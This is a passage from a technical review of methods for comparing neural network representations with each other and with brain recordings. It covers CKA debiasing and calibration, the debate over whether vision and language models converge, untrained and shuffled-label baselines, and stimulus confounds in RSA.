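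Raw CKA was high for random numbers. For the recordings, it rose from layer to layer in the same way before and after shuffling, so the rise alone is not evidence about the visual system. The real fMRI responses scored only slightly above the shuffled ones, and the real MEG responses scored no higher. A study without the shuffled control could have reported that both networks matched the MEG data and that their later layers matched it best.

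### Debiased CKA

The boost comes from the diagonals of the tables of inner products. A diagonal entry is the inner product of a response pattern with itself. It is positive in every system under every pairing, so raw CKA treats it as agreement. Debiased CKA sets both diagonals to zero. If $\mathring K$ is $XX^{\top}$ with its diagonal removed and $\mathring L$ is the same for $YY^{\top}$, the numerator becomes

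$$\mathrm{H}(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\mathring K\mathring L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^{\top}\mathring K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^{\top}\mathring L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^{\top}\mathring K\mathring L\mathbf 1\right]$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. The first term multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the products. The other two do the centering without letting the diagonal back in. Debiased CKA is $\mathrm H(K,L)/\sqrt{\mathrm H(K,K)\,\mathrm H(L,L)}$.

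Debiased CKA averages exactly zero over all shuffles, so individual scores can be slightly negative. Shi and colleagues show that its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2/(n(n-3))}$, about 0.0014 for 1,024 stimuli. On the brain data, it was zero for random numbers and shuffled recordings, was slightly positive for the real fMRI responses, and showed no alignment for the MEG responses. Murphy and colleagues point out that researchers knew of the correction by 2019 but have continued to report uncorrected scores.

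Debiasing solves the problem of having too few stimuli. Recordings from a brain also contain too few neurons, and this pushes the score the other way. In Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, the quantity of interest is the match between two whole populations of neurons, of which an experiment records $q_x$ and $q_y$. Debiased CKA underestimates it by a predictable factor:

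$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{debiased}}]\approx\frac{\mathrm{CKA}}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{\gamma_x-1}{q_x}\right)\left(1+\frac{\gamma_y-1}{q_y}\right)}}$$

where $\gamma_x$ and $\gamma_y$ are the participation ratios of the two populations. Take two perfectly matched populations with 300 effective dimensions each, and record 200 neurons from both. The score comes out at 1/(1 + 299/200), or 0.40 instead of 1. The factor doesn't depend on how well the populations match. One brain area can therefore score lower than another only because its activity has more dimensions or because the electrodes caught fewer of its cells.

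The cause resembles the diagonal problem. The denominator compares a system with itself, so each neuron is multiplied by itself, and these products inflate the total. Chun and colleagues remove them too. In their simulations where the true value was known, the new estimator recovered it from small samples of neurons.

Gröger and colleagues tried the estimator on simulated representations that shared a signal. It stayed near its maximum, while debiased CKA and their own corrected score gave similar, much lower values. This is probably because the estimator treats the noise in each unit as if it would average out over a larger population. That makes sense for 200 neurons out of millions, but less so for a network layer, where every unit is recorded.

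### The calibrated score

Both corrections apply only to CKA, and each took its own derivation. Gröger and colleagues propose one that works for any score with a known maximum. Shuffle the stimuli $m$ times, put the $m$ shuffled scores and the real one in order, and take as the threshold $\tau_\alpha$ the score at position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(m+1)\rceil$ from the bottom. With 200 shuffles and $\alpha$ = 0.05, that is the 191st of 201. The calibrated score is

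$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}}-\tau_\alpha}{s_{\max}-\tau_\alpha},\;0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.52 becomes (0.60 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.17. If the threshold were 0.02, as it might be for mKNN, the same raw score would become 0.59.

In the isotropic case, subtracting the chance level and dividing by the remaining range approximately recovers the true CKA. If the true CKA is $c$, the measured one is about $(c+d/n)/(1+d/n)$. With as many units as stimuli and $c$ = 0.2, this is 0.60, against a chance level of 0.50. Subtracting 0.50 and dividing by the remaining 0.50 gives 0.2. The algebra isn't as simple for real networks, but Gröger and colleagues found that calibrated CKA stayed close to debiased CKA in simulations.

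Zero on this scale marks the threshold of a significance test, which is higher than the chance level. The two nearly coincide with a thousand stimuli, because shuffled scores hardly vary, but they are far apart with four. The threshold for CKA between the network and the meter is then 0.81, so the raw score of 0.72 becomes a calibrated score of 0. Subtracting the average shuffled score of 0.45 instead, and rescaling in the same way, would give 0.49. The calibrated score is safer here, but a score of 0 may mean only that the experiment was small. The calibrated score also depends on the choice of $\alpha$, and Gröger and colleagues advise reporting the p-value next to it.

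Calibration doesn't make different measures comparable either. A calibrated CKA of 0.17 and a calibrated mKNN of 0.17 are still scores for different things.

### The best of many layer pairs

Researchers often don't know which layer of one network should correspond to which layer of another, so they commonly compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. But the highest of many chance scores is higher than a typical chance score.

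If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the best of four would lie about one standard deviation above the average, and the best of 16,384 about four. These are the numbers of layer pairs for two networks of 2 layers and two of 128, the range that Gröger and colleagues simulated with random data. The best raw CKA rose with depth although nothing in the data matched. Real layers resemble their neighbours, which makes the effective number of comparisons smaller, but Gröger and colleagues prove a bound that holds without independence:

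$$\mathbb{E}[\max]\le\mu+C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

where $\mu$ bounds the typical chance score, $\sigma$ its spread, $M$ is the number of layer pairs and $C$ is a constant.

This kind of luck adds little when there are many stimuli. With 1,024 stimuli, four standard deviations of debiased CKA come to less than 0.006. For raw CKA, the differences in chance level between layers probably matter more. Taking the maximum across layers favours those whose activity spreads over the most directions, and a deeper network has more layers where that might happen.

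The remedy is to put the maximum inside the shuffling. For each shuffle, apply the same reordering of stimuli to every layer of the second network, recompute all the scores, and keep the highest. This gives a null distribution of maxima, with its own threshold $\tau_\alpha^{\max}$, and the calibrated maximum is

$$T_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{T_{\text{obs}}-\tau_\alpha^{\max}}{s_{\max}-\tau_\alpha^{\max}},\;0\right)$$

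Using one reordering for all layers preserves the resemblance between neighbouring layers. If the threshold in the example rises from 0.52 to 0.55 because the 0.60 was the highest of many scores, the calibrated score drops from 0.17 to 0.11. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the highest result works less well, because that maximum still grew with depth in the simulations.

### Do vision and language models converge?

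In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, they converge on a common representation of reality, even if one learned from images and the other from text. Their evidence was that more capable vision and language models agree more about which items are similar. They gave the vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, gave the language models the captions, and scored the match by mKNN with k = 10.

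More capable models also tend to be wider and deeper, so chance levels could produce a trend of this kind without any convergence. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same kind of data, with 12 language models from three families and 17 vision models from five, 204 pairs in all. The widths ran from about a fifth of the number of stimuli to eight times that number. For each pair they took the best score over all layer pairs and calibrated the maximum. Then they computed how strongly the score correlated with the capability of the language model:

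| Measure | Raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a radial kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

(The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of 48 pairs.) Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic one because two systems with the same geometry must have the same neighbours, but the reverse isn't true. Comparing video models with language models gave similar results.

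The models agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how near those neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues used a version of CKA with a kernel so narrow that only very close items count. Its raw scores were near 1, which would normally suggest a close match. After calibration, the scores were about zero, and for most pairs of models they didn't differ significantly from chance.

The mKNN result is strong evidence that width and depth did not create the trend that Huh and colleagues reported, because mKNN's chance level is 0.01 for every pair. On CKA, all 204 pairs still matched better than chance, so the models do share some overall geometry. Their tendency to share more of it as capability grows weakened, with the correlation falling from 0.86 to 0.45, but did not disappear. The 204 pairs include only 12 language models, so the correlation is based on only 12 levels of capability.

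Three papers from 2026 dispute how to interpret these trends, one over the number of stimuli, one over what counts as global structure, and one over the calibration itself.

### Larger evaluation sets

In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Sophia Koepke and colleagues extended the neighbour comparison to about a million pictures and captions. According to Shi and colleagues, mKNN between vision and language models collapsed when the number of neighbours stayed at 10, and held up only when that number grew in proportion to the dataset. Koepke and colleagues concluded that the shared structure is coarse.

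Some fall is inevitable, because the ten nearest pictures out of a million are much more alike than the ten nearest out of a thousand, so with k fixed at 10, mKNN tests finer distinctions as the set grows. Shi and colleagues compared vision and language models on nested sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs. The median overlap fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, and the lower figure is about one shared neighbour for every twelve photographs. The chance level fell faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the overlap rose from about twice chance to about fourteen times. When k was the same proportion of the set, the medians for k = 10 and k = 100 agreed to within 4%.

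The change of scale explains only part of the collapse, and Shi and colleagues claim no more than that. They also compared language models that differed only in their random training seed, and for these the overlap hardly changed as the set grew. It fell somewhat for pairs of vision models and much more for vision–language pairs. Networks can therefore agree on fine distinctions, but vision and language models mostly don't, which fits the conclusion that the two share coarse structure. Shi and colleagues also planned a direct test of their theory of how overlap changes with scale, but they never ran it because every method they tried for making the predictions failed a preliminary check.

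None of this supports or refutes the trend with capability, which comes from comparing models at one set size. But the figure of 9% shared neighbours is specific to a set of 256 photographs, and readers need both the number of stimuli and the number of neighbours to interpret it.

### Spanning trees

Gröger and colleagues compared a local measure that ignores distances with global measures that use them. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argue that because these measures differ in two ways, a fair test needs a global measure that also ignores distances. They use the minimum spanning tree, the set of $n-1$ links that joins all the stimuli with the least total length. Their score is the share of links that two systems' trees have in common. Its chance level is $2/n$, or 0.002 for 1,024 stimuli, because a tree contains $n-1$ of the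 $n(n-1)/2$ possible links.

Tree overlap still rose with capability after the same calibration of the maximum. You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods, and that the distinction that matters is between which items are related and how far apart they are.

To test the second half of this, they gave each shared link or neighbour a weight that shrinks as the two systems disagree about its length:

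$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde D_X-\log \tilde D_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\tilde D$ is a distance after rescaling and $\tau$ (here a tolerance, unrelated to the threshold above) sets how strict the comparison is. As they tightened the tolerance, both scores fell and their trends flattened. But the weights are never above 1, so the raw scores had to fall. The moderate setting, $\tau$ = 0.01, is also severe, since a difference of 1% in length cuts a link's weight to 0.37. Multiplying every score by a small number flattens any trend. The experiment shows that models don't agree on distances to within a percent or so, which leaves room for looser agreement that grows with capability.

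Shi and colleagues object to the first half. Every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each stimulus to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. For example, the meter's tree links red to orange, orange to green, and green to blue, and only the orange–green link doesn't join a colour to its nearest neighbour. In the 136 vision–language pairs that Shi and colleagues examined, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the shared links, so tree overlap mostly measures the same thing as mKNN with k = 1.

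The remaining links connect separate clusters, so any evidence of global agreement must come from them. In at least 93% of pairs, the models shared more of these links than expected by chance, so there is some agreement beyond neighbourhoods. It is unclear whether this agreement grows with model size. In the BLOOMZ family of language models, the correlation with size at the last layer was 0.57, which was not significant.

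### When calibration itself changes the trend

The most direct challenge to the Aristotelian reading, also from Shi and colleagues, appeared in October 2026. They argue that calibrating a maximum over layers can remove a real trend in CKA. The threshold for the maximum lies close to the highest chance level of any layer pair, and that pair may not have the best score.

In a hypothetical example, a small language model reaches its best CKA with a vision model, 0.40, at a layer where the chance level is 0.10, and its highest chance level at any layer is 0.20. A large model reaches 0.50, also at a layer where chance is 0.10, but another of its layers has a chance level of 0.40. Calibrating the maximum gives about 0.20/0.80, or 0.25, for the small model and 0.10/0.60, or 0.17, for the large one. This ranks the large model lower, even though it is the better match at the layers that produced the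 best scores, where the same correction would give 0.44 for the large model and 0.33 for the small one.

This can't happen to mKNN, whose chance level is the same at every layer, so the contrast between the two measures might come from the procedure. Shi and colleagues tested the idea on four families of language models. The figures are correlations between model size and the best CKA over layers, averaged over vision models:

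| Family | Raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The threshold followed the highest chance level in every family. In the first three families, that level rose at least as fast as the raw score, and the trend vanished, weakened or reversed. In Pythia, the raw score rose about four times as fast as the threshold, and the trend remained. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of each network, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that convergence in overall geometry remains an open question.

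Their case also has gaps. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contributed only three model sizes each, too few for any trend to be significant. Shi and colleagues had predicted that calibration would weaken the trend for Pythia, but it barely did. They had also predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would keep its direction if they calibrated each layer pair before taking the maximum, as the invented example would suggest, but it reversed to −0.88. Comparing the best score with the wrong layer's threshold therefore can't fully explain the reversal, at least for LLaMA-1.

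Calibration should barely change debiased CKA, because its chance level is zero at every layer. Shi and colleagues found that calibration moved its trends by 0.06 or less. But Gröger and colleagues report that calibration took the trend of their unbiased CKA, which uses the same correction, from 0.65 to −0.01. The studies use different language models and measure trends differently, which could explain different starting values. It's hard to see how these differences could explain such a large drop in one study and almost none in the other, so the conflict remains unresolved.

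Calibration also can't correct for choices made before the score is computed. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activations and then scaled every response pattern to the same length. When Shi and colleagues did the same at the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models and subtracted the chance level, both CKA and mKNN rose with model size, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.84. When they scaled the patterns without clipping, the correlations became −1.00 and −0.92. The trend in mKNN remains after calibration, but at this layer its direction depends on how the researcher handles a few extreme activations.

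## Untrained networks and networks trained on shuffled labels as baselines

Researchers use "label shuffling" for two procedures. In one, they shuffle the stimuli during analysis to produce the permutation null. In the other, they randomly reassign the category labels of the training images, so that a photograph of a dog may be labeled "kettle", and train a new network on them. That network's score is the shuffled-label baseline.

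A network can easily score above the permutation null and still score no higher than the same architecture trained on shuffled labels or left with random weights.

### Why networks with random weights score well

Take a layer of $d$ units that simply forms weighted sums of its inputs, with every weight drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/d$. If $W$ is the table of weights, two stimuli $x$ and $y$ keep their distance on average:

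$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Wx-Wy\|^2=\|x-y\|^2,\qquad \text{relative standard deviation}=\sqrt{2/d}$$

Each unit measures the difference between the stimuli along one random direction, and the errors average out over many units. With 1,000 units, a squared distance is typically off by about 4.5%, and the distance by about 2%. The layer's RDM is therefore nearly identical to the RDM of the raw inputs. If the pixel RDM for a set of photographs correlates at 0.3 with a brain area's RDM, the layer's RDM will also correlate with it at about 0.3.

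Most networks also set negative sums to zero. Youngmin Cho and Lawrence Saul worked out in 2009 what this does in a very wide layer with random weights. Two inputs with cosine similarity $c$ come out with similarity

$$c'=\frac{\sqrt{1-c^2}+(\pi-\arccos c)\,c}{\pi}$$

A similarity of 0 becomes 0.32, 0.5 becomes 0.61, and 1 stays 1. The layer brings the similarities closer together but keeps their order, so an RSA score that uses cosine distances and Spearman's coefficient would be the same as for the raw inputs. This holds for any number of such layers. At finite width, though, the differences shrink with depth until they are small compared with the random errors, so a deep untrained layer can lose structure that a shallow one keeps.

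Convolutional networks add their own structure. They apply the same small filter at every position in the image and pool neighbouring results, so even random filters pick up local contrast and tolerate small shifts. In a transformer, untrained attention spreads its weight almost evenly, so each word's state is roughly a mixture of that word and the average of its context. Passages that share many words therefore have similar states.

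An untrained language model gives each colour word a random vector, so "red" starts out no closer to "orange" than to "green", and the correlation between the model's similarities and people's colour judgments should be near zero. If a trained model scores 0.6, it therefore learned the match from text. But a model that arranged the words only by frequency would also beat this baseline. A stricter control is a model trained on text with all the words in random order, which preserves each word's frequency but destroys its contexts.

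### What a network learns from shuffled labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image networks on randomly reassigned labels. The networks learned the training labels perfectly but did no better than chance on new images. A shuffled-label network is therefore optimised, with the same architecture and inputs as the normal network, but it can't learn what distinguishes dogs from other classes because its labels are unrelated to the images.

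A network trained on shuffled labels still learns about the images. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, proved for convolutional and fully connected networks that training on random labels aligns the principal components of the weights with those of the data. Networks pretrained this way learned new tasks faster than networks trained from scratch, even after Maennel and colleagues allowed for simple effects such as the size of the weights. They also found that specialisation in the later layers can hide this benefit.

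A trained network that scores higher than its untrained version may have gained only a better fit to the statistics of images. If it also scores higher than a version trained on shuffled labels, the relation between images and labels probably mattered. This second comparison doesn't isolate what the task adds, however, because memorising random labels can damage a network's representations. The network may have to pull apart its representations of two nearly identical photographs to give them different labels.

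Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016) compared both baselines with brain data in *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics of human visual object recognition*. They tested five versions of one eight-layer architecture: untrained, trained to recognise objects, trained to recognise scenes, trained on noise images, and trained on photographs of objects with random labels. They used RSA to compare these networks with fMRI and MEG recordings from fifteen people viewing 118 other photographs.

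In inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area, the object-trained network scored higher than both the untrained and random-label networks. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, the untrained network scored highest, followed by the object-trained network and then the random-label network. The random-label network, which was trained on the photographs without a usable task, still correlated with both areas but did not reproduce the object-trained network's advantage in inferior temporal cortex.

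The networks differed more clearly in how the order of their layers related to the timing of brain activity. Later layers of the object-trained network tended to match the brain at later moments, with a correlation of 0.35 between layer number and the time of the best match. The correlation was −0.01 for the random-label network and −0.6 for the untrained one, whose later layers tended to match earlier moments. Cichy and colleagues concluded that architecture is enough for some similarity, but that the positive correlation requires training on real categories. Each condition had only one network, so an unusual random initialization could have affected any of these results.

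### Weight permutation in models of hearing

For another baseline, the researcher shuffles a trained network's weights within each stage. This preserves the architecture and each stage's mix of large and small weights but removes the arrangement that training produced.

| Baseline | What it shares with the trained network | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Architecture | All effects of training |
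| Weight-permuted | Architecture, mix of weight values | Arrangement of the weights |
| Shuffled-label | Architecture, training inputs, optimisation | Relation between inputs and labels |

Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, used permutation because they didn't know how some of their networks had been initialised. They tested 19 audio networks, nine published by others and ten of their own, on 165 two-second recordings of natural sounds. Two groups, of 8 and 20 people, had heard these sounds during fMRI. For each voxel (a small block of tissue in the scan), the researchers used ridge regression (linear prediction with a penalty on large coefficients) to predict the response from the network's units. They fitted the regression on 83 sounds and tested it on the other 82. They also computed RSA scores.

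Every permuted network scored below its trained version, and none beat a standard hand-designed filter model of the auditory cortex. The trained versions of all ten in-house networks and about half of the published ones did beat the filter model. Both the regression and RSA showed this pattern. The analysis also used the best of each permuted network's many stages, so that selection can't explain the trained networks' advantage.

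An earlier study had broken the fMRI responses down into six components, and the permuted networks predicted two of them well. Both reflect the frequency of a sound, which a convolutional network makes explicit whatever its weights if its input comes from a simulated cochlea. Training made the most difference for the components that respond to pitch, speech and music. An overall score can therefore hide which parts of a match depend on learning and which depend on the format of the input.

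### Do untrained networks match V1 better than trained ones?

Many studies have followed up the V1 result of Cichy and colleagues. Farahat (2025) reports in a doctoral thesis that sufficiently complex convolutional networks with random weights predict early visual cortex well, but not late visual cortex. In *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment Across Biologically Plausible Learning* (2026), a single pass through the training data lowered the match with V1 by 25–90%, depending on the learning rule. These results suggest that learning to recognise objects makes a network less like the early visual system, but the evidence for this has recently weakened.

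*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) compared fMRI data from three people who saw 720 photographs with a small convolutional network before and after training. At V1, the untrained network had an RSA score of 0.053 and the trained network had 0.022. In an object-selective area, the trained network scored higher (0.008 versus −0.003). The untrained network's advantage at V1 disappeared when the photographs had the same low resolution as the training images.

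A follow-up in November 2026 traced most of the advantage to a step in data processing. Some voxels respond strongly to every photograph, so all the response patterns share a profile. For example, if two photographs evoke the patterns (1, −2, 1) and (−1, 2, −1) in three voxels, their correlation is −1. Adding the profile (6, 0, −6) to both gives (7, −2, −5) and (5, 2, −7), which correlate at 0.85. When the shared profile is strong, any two photographs that evoke strong responses have similar patterns, and the RDM mostly reflects how strong each response was. An untrained network's RDM also tends to reflect response strength, more so than a trained network's, so it agrees with the brain's RDM.

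Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention*, tested this explanation by removing the profile, which reduced the untrained network's advantage from 0.030 to 0.005. In a second dataset, with eight people and 515 photographs, the trained network led by 0.012 under the standard processing. Leutenegger predicted that the untrained network would lead if the profile stayed in, and it did, by 0.116 on average and in all eight people. Removing the effect of response strength from both RDMs put the trained network ahead again, by 0.009.

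With ridge regression, the trained network scored higher in both datasets, at every level of spatial detail tested. A shared profile can't affect this result because it adds a constant to each voxel, which the regression absorbs. Cichy and colleagues measured responses relative to rest and correlated the patterns without centering them, so a shared profile may also explain their V1 result.

A shared profile doesn't fully explain the untrained network's lead. With Euclidean distances, which a shared profile can't affect, the network still led by 0.023 in the first dataset, though not in the second. Leutenegger is a single independent researcher, and 24 of 88 predictions failed, but the successful prediction in new data is strong evidence that the processing step matters.

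### Control tasks for probes

John Hewitt and Percy Liang applied the shuffled-label idea to a different method, probing, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal states. High accuracy might mean that the states carry the property in an accessible form, or only that the probe is powerful enough to learn the answers itself.

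In a control task, every word gets a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. "Dog" might always be tag 17 and "cat" tag 4. The tags have no linguistic pattern, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

They probed ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe on its first layer identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and had a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with one hidden layer was 97.3% accurate, but its selectivity was only 4.5 points because it could also memorise nearly all the random tags. The two probes would have looked like equally good evidence about ELMo if judged by accuracy alone.

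Control tasks and training on shuffled labels both measure how well a system does when there is no rule to learn. A control task leaves the network unchanged and retrains only the probe, so it measures what the probe can do on its own. To find out whether the network's training made a property readable, a researcher still has to run the same probe on an untrained network. Similarity scores such as CKA and RSA have no probe to train, but ridge regression has much the same problem because it learns a mapping.

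### When the untrained network scores nearly as high

Such a tie means that the score alone is no evidence that training produced the match. It doesn't show that the network learned nothing, or nothing that resembles the brain. In Leutenegger's first study, the trained network had a lower V1 score than the untrained one, but it classified 75% of new images correctly, compared with 10% for the untrained network.

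Two networks can reach the same score by matching different parts of the target. Suppose the trained and untrained RDMs both correlate at $r$ with a brain RDM, and at $\rho$ with each other. The best linear combination of the two explains this share of the variance in the brain's distances:

$$R^2=\frac{2r^2}{1+\rho}$$

Suppose a trained and an untrained network each score $r$ = 0.6, so that each alone explains 36% of the variance. If the two networks correlate at 0.9 with each other, together they explain 38%, so training added almost nothing to the match. If they correlate at only 0.2, together they explain 60%, so the trained network matches much that the untrained one misses. The difference between their scores is zero in both cases. To measure what training contributed, researchers should therefore test how much the trained network improves a prediction that already includes the untrained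 one. They should use new stimuli for this test, because adding a predictor always improves the fit to the stimuli used for fitting.

Trained and untrained networks can also score alike because the test is easy. For *Brittle Brain Encoding*, Harel, Paugam and colleagues (2025) recorded 84 hours of fMRI from five people playing Super Mario Bros. They predicted the responses from a network trained to play the game, from the same network untrained, and from a random projection of the game console's memory. On familiar levels, all three explained about 30% of the variance in the best-predicted areas. The trained network usually did best and the memory worst, by small but significant margins. On two new levels, all three scores fell sharply, mostly by more than the differences between them. Harel and colleagues hadn't expected any of these systems to work like a brain, and the console's memory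 clearly doesn't. Predicting responses well on familiar levels was therefore poor evidence that the trained network works like a brain.

Comparing scores from several stages of training can be more informative than comparing only those from before and after. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi et al., 2025) did this for language models, using 34 checkpoints and eight model sizes. The models' match with the brain's language network followed their growing command of grammar more closely than their knowledge of the world or ability to reason. This can't prove that grammar caused the match, but it narrows down what the models were learning as the match grew.

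### Which random network, and how to compare it

Untrained networks with the same architecture can score differently depending on their starting weights. In Leutenegger's comparison of learning rules, the networks trained with two of the rules started from random weights about 2.4 times larger than those of the untrained baseline. Any difference between these networks and the baseline therefore combines the effects of training and starting weights.

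Batch normalisation causes a less visible problem because its layers rescale each unit using an average and a variance recorded from data, and an untrained network has only default values. Leutenegger tested untrained networks with the defaults and with values recorded from real images. In one subject, their RSA scores differed by 0.047, more than the 0.028 difference between the default version and the trained network. The two untrained versions' ridge regression scores differed by only 0.002. A related mistake affected *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment Across Biologically Plausible Learning*, where two learning rules had seemed to preserve the match with V1 only because their batch-normalisation layers had stayed in training mode during the test.

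Standard initialisation scales the weights so that signals stay about equally strong from layer to layer, but permuting trained weights doesn't guarantee this. A permuted network may score badly because its signals have died out or exploded, which would make the trained network look better than it should. Ideally, a study would use the trained network's actual starting weights as a baseline, along with several other random initialisations. If a trained network scores higher than each of 19 untrained ones, the add-one formula gives a p-value of 1/20.

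Researchers often report the untrained score as a percentage of the trained one. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) shows how much this can depend on the measure. A random ResNet-18, a common image network, predicted held-out brain responses with an accuracy of 0.239, while three pretrained vision transformers scored 0.293 to 0.319. That makes the random network 75–82% as good. On a second score, for how much of the space of brain responses a model recovers, it had 0.551 against 0.775 to 0.823, or 67–71%. (These are different architectures, so neither gap measures the effect of training alone.)

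Expressing an untrained network's score as a percentage of the trained network's also requires a meaningful zero. If the trained network has a raw CKA of 0.60 and the untrained one 0.55, the ratio is 92%. If chance is 0.50 for both, the scores above chance are 0.10 and 0.05, and the ratio is 50%. The difference is 0.05 either way, so it is safer to report, although noise in the brain data shrinks it. Training can also change how many directions the activity spreads over, so the two networks may need separate chance levels. Where the untrained score is negative, as in Leutenegger's results for the object-selective area, a percentage is meaningless.

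### Architecture as a hypothesis about the brain

Some researchers object to subtracting the untrained score. Convolutional architectures have built-in assumptions that nearby points belong together, that the same pattern can appear anywhere, and that complex features consist of simpler ones. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* treats these assumptions as knowledge that evolution could have built into visual systems. In *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* (2025), Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner argue that if an untrained convolutional network matches the visual cortex, the match may be a discovery about the cortex.

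Whether the objection succeeds depends on the claim. If the claim is only that a network resembles the visual cortex, the source of the resemblance doesn't matter, and subtracting the untrained score would throw away part of the evidence. But the match that random weights already provide is no evidence that learning to recognise objects gives a network brain-like representations. Claims about what a network represents also need caution, because selective units can appear without training. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports that earlier work found face-selective units in an untrained network.

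A claim about architecture also needs a baseline, which should be other untrained architectures tested on the same stimuli. The random-projection argument applies to almost any wide network, so an untrained convolutional network may score well because of the inputs rather than anything specific to convolution. Kazemian and colleagues compared untrained architectures this way and found that widening a network improved the match much more for convolutional architectures than for others.

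Kuhn (2025), in *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment*, searched automatically for architectures that match the brain with random weights. The best ones beat pretrained image classifiers on both regression and RSA. But selecting the architectures that score highest against brain data is a way of fitting that data, even though the search never adjusts a weight. A fair test of these networks therefore needs stimuli and brain recordings that the search did not use.

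## Matches produced by the choice of stimuli

Two systems that respond to entirely different features can get a high similarity score if those features vary together in the chosen stimuli. Permutation tests and calibrated scores can't detect this stimulus confound, and a comparison with an untrained network often can't either.

Imagine one system that registers only shape, with an activity of 1 for anything round and 0 for anything square, and another that registers only colour, with 1 for red and 0 for blue. A researcher tests them on forty pictures, twenty round and twenty square. In the first three rows below, every round picture is red:

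| Round pictures | Square pictures | Linear CKA | RSA (Pearson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 red | 20 blue | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 red | 15 blue, 5 red | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 20 red | 10 blue, 10 red | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 10 red, 10 blue | 10 red, 10 blue | 0.00 | −0.03 |

With five red squares, CKA is 0.60. Fewer than one shuffle in a million would reach that, and the calibrated score is still above 0.5. Both results are correct, since the two systems arrange these forty pictures in much the same way. But the score doesn't show that one system ignores colour and the other ignores shape. In the last row, the same two systems no longer match.

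Fodor and Lepore made a similar point about concepts in 1999. One person might think of a dog as small in size and medium in speed, and another as small in usefulness and medium in furriness. The dog has the same position in both people's spaces, but they think of dogs differently.

### High scores from a single pixel

*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) reports four simulations that test whether this happens in more realistic systems. The first used 100 points in a plane, grouped in two clusters. The similarity of two points depended on the distance between them in one system, and only on the angle between them as seen from the origin in the other. When the clusters lay around (1, 8) and (8, 1), they were far apart and in different directions from the origin, so the two RDMs correlated strongly.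 When the clusters lay around (1, 1) and (8, 8), they were still far apart but in the same direction, and the correlation was low.

The second simulation used VGG-16, a standard image network, and photographs from ten categories. The researchers trained one version on the original photographs and another on the photographs with a single pixel added to each, at a position that indicated the category. They chose the ten positions so that the distances between them correlated above 0.9 with the distances between the categories in the first network. The second network learned to classify by the pixel alone, and its accuracy was nearly perfect with the pixel and near chance without it.

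The two networks' RSA score was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks when the test images contained the pixel, but low when they didn't. It was also much lower for networks whose pixel positions were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the ordinary network's distances. Dujmović and colleagues computed these scores on 50 images, five per category, chosen because they were typical of their category in the ordinary network. This selection probably made the match cleaner than it would be on a random sample.

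The third simulation replaced the ordinary network with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques, which had seen 3,200 images of eight kinds of object. A network that relied on a small white patch matched the macaque RDM about as well as a network trained on natural photographs. The supplement to an earlier version, *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, reports no significant difference between the two networks' scores (p = 0.38). When the RDM compared all 3,200 images instead of eight category averages, the patch network scored higher than the network trained on natural photographs.

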